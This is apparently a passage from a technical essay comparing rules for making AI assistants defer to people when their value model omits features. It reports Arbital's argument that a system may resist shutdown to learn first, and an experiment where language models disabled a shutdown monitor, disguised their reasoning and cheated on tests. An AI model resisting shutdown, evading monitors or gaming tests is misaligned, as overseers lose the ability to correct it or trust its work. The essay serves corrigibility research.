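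In the two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator. Each square instead produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. When the designer fitted the proxy directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the robot again avoided lava. Its hypothesis space included reward functions that penalised the unusual numbers lava produced, and the designer's choice gave no reason to rule them out.

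When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and could label it as target, so the robot's inference relied on labels that had lost much of the information distinguishing lava. A developer can cause the same problem by summarising data before passing them to the value model. If our assistant's input describes each plan only by its time and cost, a broad prior over those two features can't recover the missing information about disclosure.

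Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the prior must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot received only the colour of each square, as amounts of red, green and blue, its linear reward functions probably couldn't represent the true one. In their maps the lava is red, the target is yellow and the dirt is brown. Yellow and brown both contain red, so a penalty on red would also apply to the target and the dirt.

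### Choosing what to compare with

A worst-case rule needs a reference point, unlike a rule that maximises the mean. Adding the same amount to every option's value never changes which option has the highest mean, but it can change which has the best worst case if that amount depends on the uncertain weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position and the average features from training. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

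The outcome can depend on which plan the assistant uses as its reference point. So far, we have compared the new plan with a familiar alternative that discloses little. Suppose instead that the intrusive plan is already in place and someone proposes the discreet one. Switching would lose two units of time, save one unit of money and disclose three units less, so its true value is +8. But the assistant's worst case is a weight of about +5.6 on disclosure, which gives switching a score of about -18. If the assistant uses the current plan as its reference, it will therefore keep disclosing the data.

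The same caution makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to using the posterior well. In our example, a broad posterior gives the assistant a reason to ask in either direction, whereas avoidance alone preserves whatever the system treats as normal.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds directly on this work. It also infers a distribution over rewards, then avoids actions whose rewards vary widely across that distribution. It describes the same choices about whether to take the worst case at each step or over a whole path, and what to compare it with. In the original experiments, taking the worst case at each step was more reliable because no single sampled reward function had to capture every danger. Bajgar and colleagues make the inference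 practical for larger problems, but their test with an unknown square still uses a broad prior set by hand.

### A checklist for an enlarged model

A developer can check four things before relying on an enlarged model to be cautious about a feature:

1. **Can the model represent the feature?** Take two plans that differ only in that feature and compare the inputs that the model receives. If the inputs are identical, the model can't tell the plans apart.
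2. **Is its weight still uncertain?** Check the spread of the plan's score after training. Data in which the feature varies will narrow the spread, which is a good thing if the model has learned the right weight but dangerous if another omitted feature has biased it.
3. **Does the prior allow large values?** Work out how large the weight would have to be to reverse the decision, which for the intrusive plan means anything below -1/3, and see how much probability the prior gives to such weights. Then do the same for the largest weight that seems plausible.
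4. **Does the decision rule respond to uncertainty?** Widen the posterior while keeping its mean fixed, and see whether the system asks or chooses differently. If it does neither, a broader prior with the same mean won't make it more cautious.

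## Choosing a rule for deference when the model may stay wrong

A developer can run those checks only on features they have thought of. If the value model may be missing other features, the developer needs to know what the system will do once it has learned everything its model allows, and whether a different rule could make it defer anyway.

### The argument from full updating

The argument for keeping a system uncertain about human preferences is that it has a reason to defer while people know something it doesn't. But a system that can learn from people may be able to learn what they know without deferring. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this to argue against relying on uncertainty to make a system defer.

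Suppose a powerful system is pursuing a goal when its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that the goal was wrong and that one of two other goals is right, each equally likely. Pursuing the right one would be worth 10, and pursuing the wrong one would be worth 0. A compromise would be worth 4 either way. People working without the system would achieve 6, because they know what they want but are less capable. Shutting down is therefore better than compromising or guessing, which is worth 5 on average.

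Arbital then adds the option of preventing the shutdown, studying people until the system knows which goal is right, and pursuing that goal. This is worth 10 minus the value lost in finding out, so the system will resist shutdown if that loss is less than 4. *The Veto Variable* notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues flagged the same weakness in their own result. If a system has another source of the same information, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide.

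Learning human preferences could end well if the true preferences are among the system's hypotheses. If they aren't, the system will settle on a wrong target and no longer have a reason to let anyone stop it. A system that foresees this also has a reason to protect itself in advance and to resist changes to its prior.

Making the system believe that it can't learn from people doesn't solve the problem. Shutting down is worthwhile only if people's behaviour depends on which goal is right, and in that case the system can learn by watching them. If no observation could settle which goal is right, the system would act on the average of its remaining hypotheses, as it would on a fixed goal.

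Arbital acknowledges that a small error may not cause a conflict, because the system's best outcome might also be the best one for people, or be good enough that nobody objects.

### Russell's reply

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its version of the example is a system that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour.

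Russell replies that such a system is certain of something false, which should never happen. It could happen only if the designer's prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want. A well-designed system starts with a weak prior and converges gradually, and in the meantime it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing.

Russell also questions the extra option of continuing to watch people. In the off-switch game, a system proposes its action and allows a veto unless it already knows what the human will decide. Watching is also an action. If it is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with letting the system carry on. Otherwise, the system can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

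Russell adds that a prior excluding people's true values might still be good enough if it includes others so similar that pursuing them would give people 99.9% of the achievable value. That would probably be much better than people could manage on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that a system stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from human values. If someone did find a rule that led to the right values, the resulting system would be safe to leave in charge. It still wouldn't let anyone correct it, so a mistake in the rule would be permanent.

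With a small penalty for asking, our assistant stops asking about the intrusive plan after about a dozen ratings, so a system can stop deferring long before it is fully updated.

The near-miss argument is sound as Russell states it, but he defines closeness by the outcome of pursuing the learned values. A model that omits a feature can lead to a bad outcome even if it looks close to the truth by other measures, as our assistant's model does on plans like those in training.

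### What the two sides agree on

Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that a system with a fixed goal has no incentive to let people switch it off. Astral Codex Ten suggests that their disagreement depends on whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if this could happen, and Russell's works otherwise.

The system in the example therefore fails because of misspecification. Its prior excluded the truth, and uncertainty among the remaining hypotheses couldn't make up for that. A prior that includes every computable value function is easy to describe, but nobody could do the calculations in practice. The system would also need a correct theory of how people's values lead to their behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that facts alone can't justify a choice of prior over values, and that if some human values are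 incommensurable, there is no single true utility function for a system to find.

Russell compares a learning procedure to an algorithm for square roots, which improves on guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. Uncertainty can also make a system cautious while it learns, and that caution may last long enough if people keep improving the model. But developers still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given enough data. Without one, they need a rule for deference that works even when the value model is wrong.

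### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised system that avoids doing things for the first time. It has a posterior over models of the world, each of which predicts what the system will observe and how much reward it will get, from 0 to 1. It also has a human mentor who can choose an action for it. At each step, the system does the following:

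1. It lists its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share q, such as 95%.
2. For each course of action, it finds the lowest expected reward that any listed model predicts. Its own plan is the course for which this worst case is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. If these predict that the mentor would beat its own worst case by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose. It also does this if its own worst case is 0.

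Let E be an event that has never happened, such as sending the user's passport to a new company. One of the system's models matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so no observation before E can distinguish it from the true model. If q is high enough, this model stays on the list, and the worst-case reward for any plan that causes E is zero. The system then chooses something else or leaves the decision to the mentor.

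Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$P(\text{the system causes } E \text{ for the first time without the mentor}) \le \frac{1-q}{p_E}$$

where p_E is the prior probability of the model that predicts zero reward after E. If p_E is 1 in 10,000, keeping this risk below 1% takes a q of 99.9999%.

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The result also holds if the system's real reward ignores E, but the rule fails if the system's records leave E out. If an intrusive plan and a discreet one look identical to our assistant, none of its models can treat them differently. Pessimism about only the weights on time and cost wouldn't help either, because after 10,000 ratings the lowest score for the intrusive plan in the central 95% of the posterior is still +3.9.

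The guarantee covers only things that have not happened before. If the mentor once sent a passport to a new company for a good reason, the system may later follow that precedent for a bad reason.

Almost everything is new at first, so a very pessimistic system would ask its mentor for help often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking eventually falls to zero and that the system eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. So this system also stops deferring, as Yudkowsky would expect, but precedent still limits what it does without asking. It can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, the system learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

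These results require the system's models of the world to include the true one, and its models of the mentor to include the mentor's real behaviour. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by allowing enormous sets of models, but this makes the calculations intractable. They also give no bound on how long the system takes to match the mentor. A practical version would have to approximate the rule, and the guarantee might not hold for the approximation.

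### Ranking approval above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) separates deference from the value model. The system has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task well. The learned value model can supply the last objective, which is weighted so that it cannot override the first.

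Suppose task scores run from -10 to +10 and the five weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The system scores +1 on the first objective if it waits and -1 if it acts alone, so acting alone loses 86 points. It could gain at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 20 = 85 points on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined, so it waits for approval even if its value model is badly biased and completely certain.

Nayebi proves that in a single round the system always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. But the human benefits on average only if they veto every plan that looks worse than switching off, given what they have seen, and if switching off does no harm on average.

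This system asks the user even when its model omits a feature, but the omission can make the answer useless. A user who is told only about time and cost may approve the intrusive plan. The truthfulness objective doesn't prevent this, because it penalises false statements but not omissions. The objective of avoiding irreversible effects would help only if it measured something that disclosure affects.

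Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives learned with some error, but the conditions are very restrictive. One of the theorem's safety margins can be no larger than the weight on reversibility. The theorem requires that margin to exceed 2γ/(1-γ) times the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score, where γ is the discount factor. That sum is more than four times the weight on reversibility, so γ must be below 1/9, which means a reward one step later counts for less than a ninth as much as one now. The bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it offers little assurance about a system that plans far ahead.

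The main drawback is that the assistant must ask for approval of every plan. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the related problem of when to apply human oversight if the capacity for it is limited. If our assistant used its own value model to decide which questions to skip, it would skip the one about the intrusive plan.

In their paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues use a strict ranking more narrowly, putting obedience to the user's instruction about shutdown first and the task second. A large bonus for obeying isn't enough, because the scores from several tasks can add up to more than the bonus. If the bonus is 10 and each intrusive plan scores +4, three plans total 12. Under a strict ranking, no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. The model doesn't have to ask constant questions, but the user has to notice a problem in time to give the instruction.

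Benavoli and colleagues warn that strict rankings work less well for principles when it is uncertain how they apply. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, because driving always risks a fatal accident. An order to shut down is easier to rank first because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its effects.

### Changing the goal so that the system accepts corrections

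Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with a goal that may be wrong and constructs a version that gives the system no reason to resist correction. The correction can be a new goal or a shutdown, as long as people send it through an agreed channel. The construction has four parts:

1. The system can refuse any update at no cost, so it has no reason to pay for another way of blocking updates, such as disabling a switch.
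2. For each action, the system predicts how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused updates.
3. Its new reward is this prediction, whether or not it really refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. It maximises only the reward for its current choice, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, which is worth 10 if it refuses to shut down, or detour first to disable the off switch, which is worth 9.

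| Action | New reward if it refuses updates | New reward if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch first | 9 | 9 + δ |

The robot does best by going straight to the target and accepting a shutdown if one comes. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, which it might do if it received a reward each time it obeyed one.

Hudson proves that the construction works for any goal that doesn't place value on which goal the system has. Until an update arrives, the system performs as well as it would have with the original goal, if the effects of its actions don't depend on which goal it has. The proof holds even if the original goal is wrong, so an omitted feature can't give the system a reason to resist correction.

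Omitting the feature can still lead the system to choose a harmful plan. Our assistant would score the intrusive plan at +4, carry it out without asking, and accept a correction afterwards, when the data would already be gone. Hudson acknowledges that serious damage can happen before anyone requests an update. An action could also unintentionally block later updates.

An experiment with three language models shows the same division between accepting correction and having a good goal. Hudson gave the models coding tasks with tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat.

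| | Told to pass the tests, could disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The new goal almost eliminated attempts to escape the monitor, but the models cheated as much as before. Hudson changed only the prompts in this experiment, and expects training on the transformed goal to have a more robust effect.

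This rule leads to neither constant asking nor paralysis. It relies on people noticing problems and on the system losing at least a little if it disrupts the update channel.

### Leaving some options uncompared

A system could also learn several utilities instead of combining everything people care about into one score. Benavoli and colleagues propose this approach and would let people say that two options are incomparable. The system ranks one option above another only if the first is better on every utility. Otherwise it leaves them unranked and takes no action.

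The paper proves that if the human makes no mistakes, neither acting nor doing nothing beats deferring. But if the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain of all the utilities, deferring is always worse than some alternative. Incomplete preferences therefore don't protect people from a system that is confidently wrong.

If our assistant had separate utilities for convenience and privacy, it wouldn't carry out the intrusive plan, because the plan is better for convenience but worse for privacy. This works only if privacy is one of the utilities. With utilities for only time and cost, the assistant would still hold back from the intrusive plan, but only because it costs more money. It would accept a plan that saved two units of time at no extra cost and disclosed three more units of data, even though that plan is worth -7.

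Adding utilities to cover possible omissions soon leads to paralysis, for example when the utilities vary independently and each is equally likely to favour either of two plans.

| Number of utilities | Chance that one plan is better on all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

With ten utilities, the assistant could almost never choose by itself, even when its user could easily compare the plans.

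### Choosing between the rules

The table shows how each rule would handle the intrusive plan if the assistant's value model covered only time and cost. The results depend heavily on what the raw description of the plan contains.

| Rule | Raw description mentions the disclosure | Nothing mentions the disclosure | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only if D exceeds the cost of asking | Acts | Acts | Almost none after enough ratings |
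| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | Avoids the plan or asks, if it has no precedent | May act | Many at first, then fewer |
| Approval ranked first (Nayebi) | Asks, and an informed user vetoes | Asks, and the user probably approves | One for every plan |
| Transformed goal (Hudson) | Acts, then accepts correction | Acts, then accepts correction if the user finds out | None required |
| Several utilities (Benavoli and colleagues) | Takes no action, but only because of the cost | Takes no action, but only because of the cost | Depends on uncertainty and human error |

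No rule reliably prevents the harm if neither the assistant nor its user can find out what a plan discloses. A simple improvement would be to show the user the booking form itself instead of the assistant's summary of time and cost.

If the user can see the details, the choice of rule depends mainly on whether mistakes are reversible. Nobody can take back a disclosed passport, so the assistant should get approval before sending one. If the user can cancel a booking for free, accepting corrections afterwards may be enough, and the assistant doesn't have to ask first. A developer could combine the two rules, although any list of irreversible actions can also be incomplete. The software that applies the rule may also have errors, and a separate, verified shutdown module of the kind Carey proposes would help with those.

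On plans like those in training, following an informed user's orders was worth 0.37 more per decision than following the assistant's own scores. If asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.01, asking every time is clearly worthwhile, even though the assistant's own calculation of D implies that it isn't.

A developer wouldn't know the figure of 0.37, but could estimate the value of asking without using the value model. The user would review, in full detail, a random sample of the plans the assistant intends to carry out. Suppose each missed intrusive plan does 8 units of harm, and ignore good plans that the user rejects by mistake. Asking about every plan is then worthwhile if more than one in 800 is intrusive. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the user would have to review about 2,400 plans without finding an intrusive one. The sample must come from the plans the assistant chooses,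 because its search for high scores can make harmful plans much more common among them than among all available plans.
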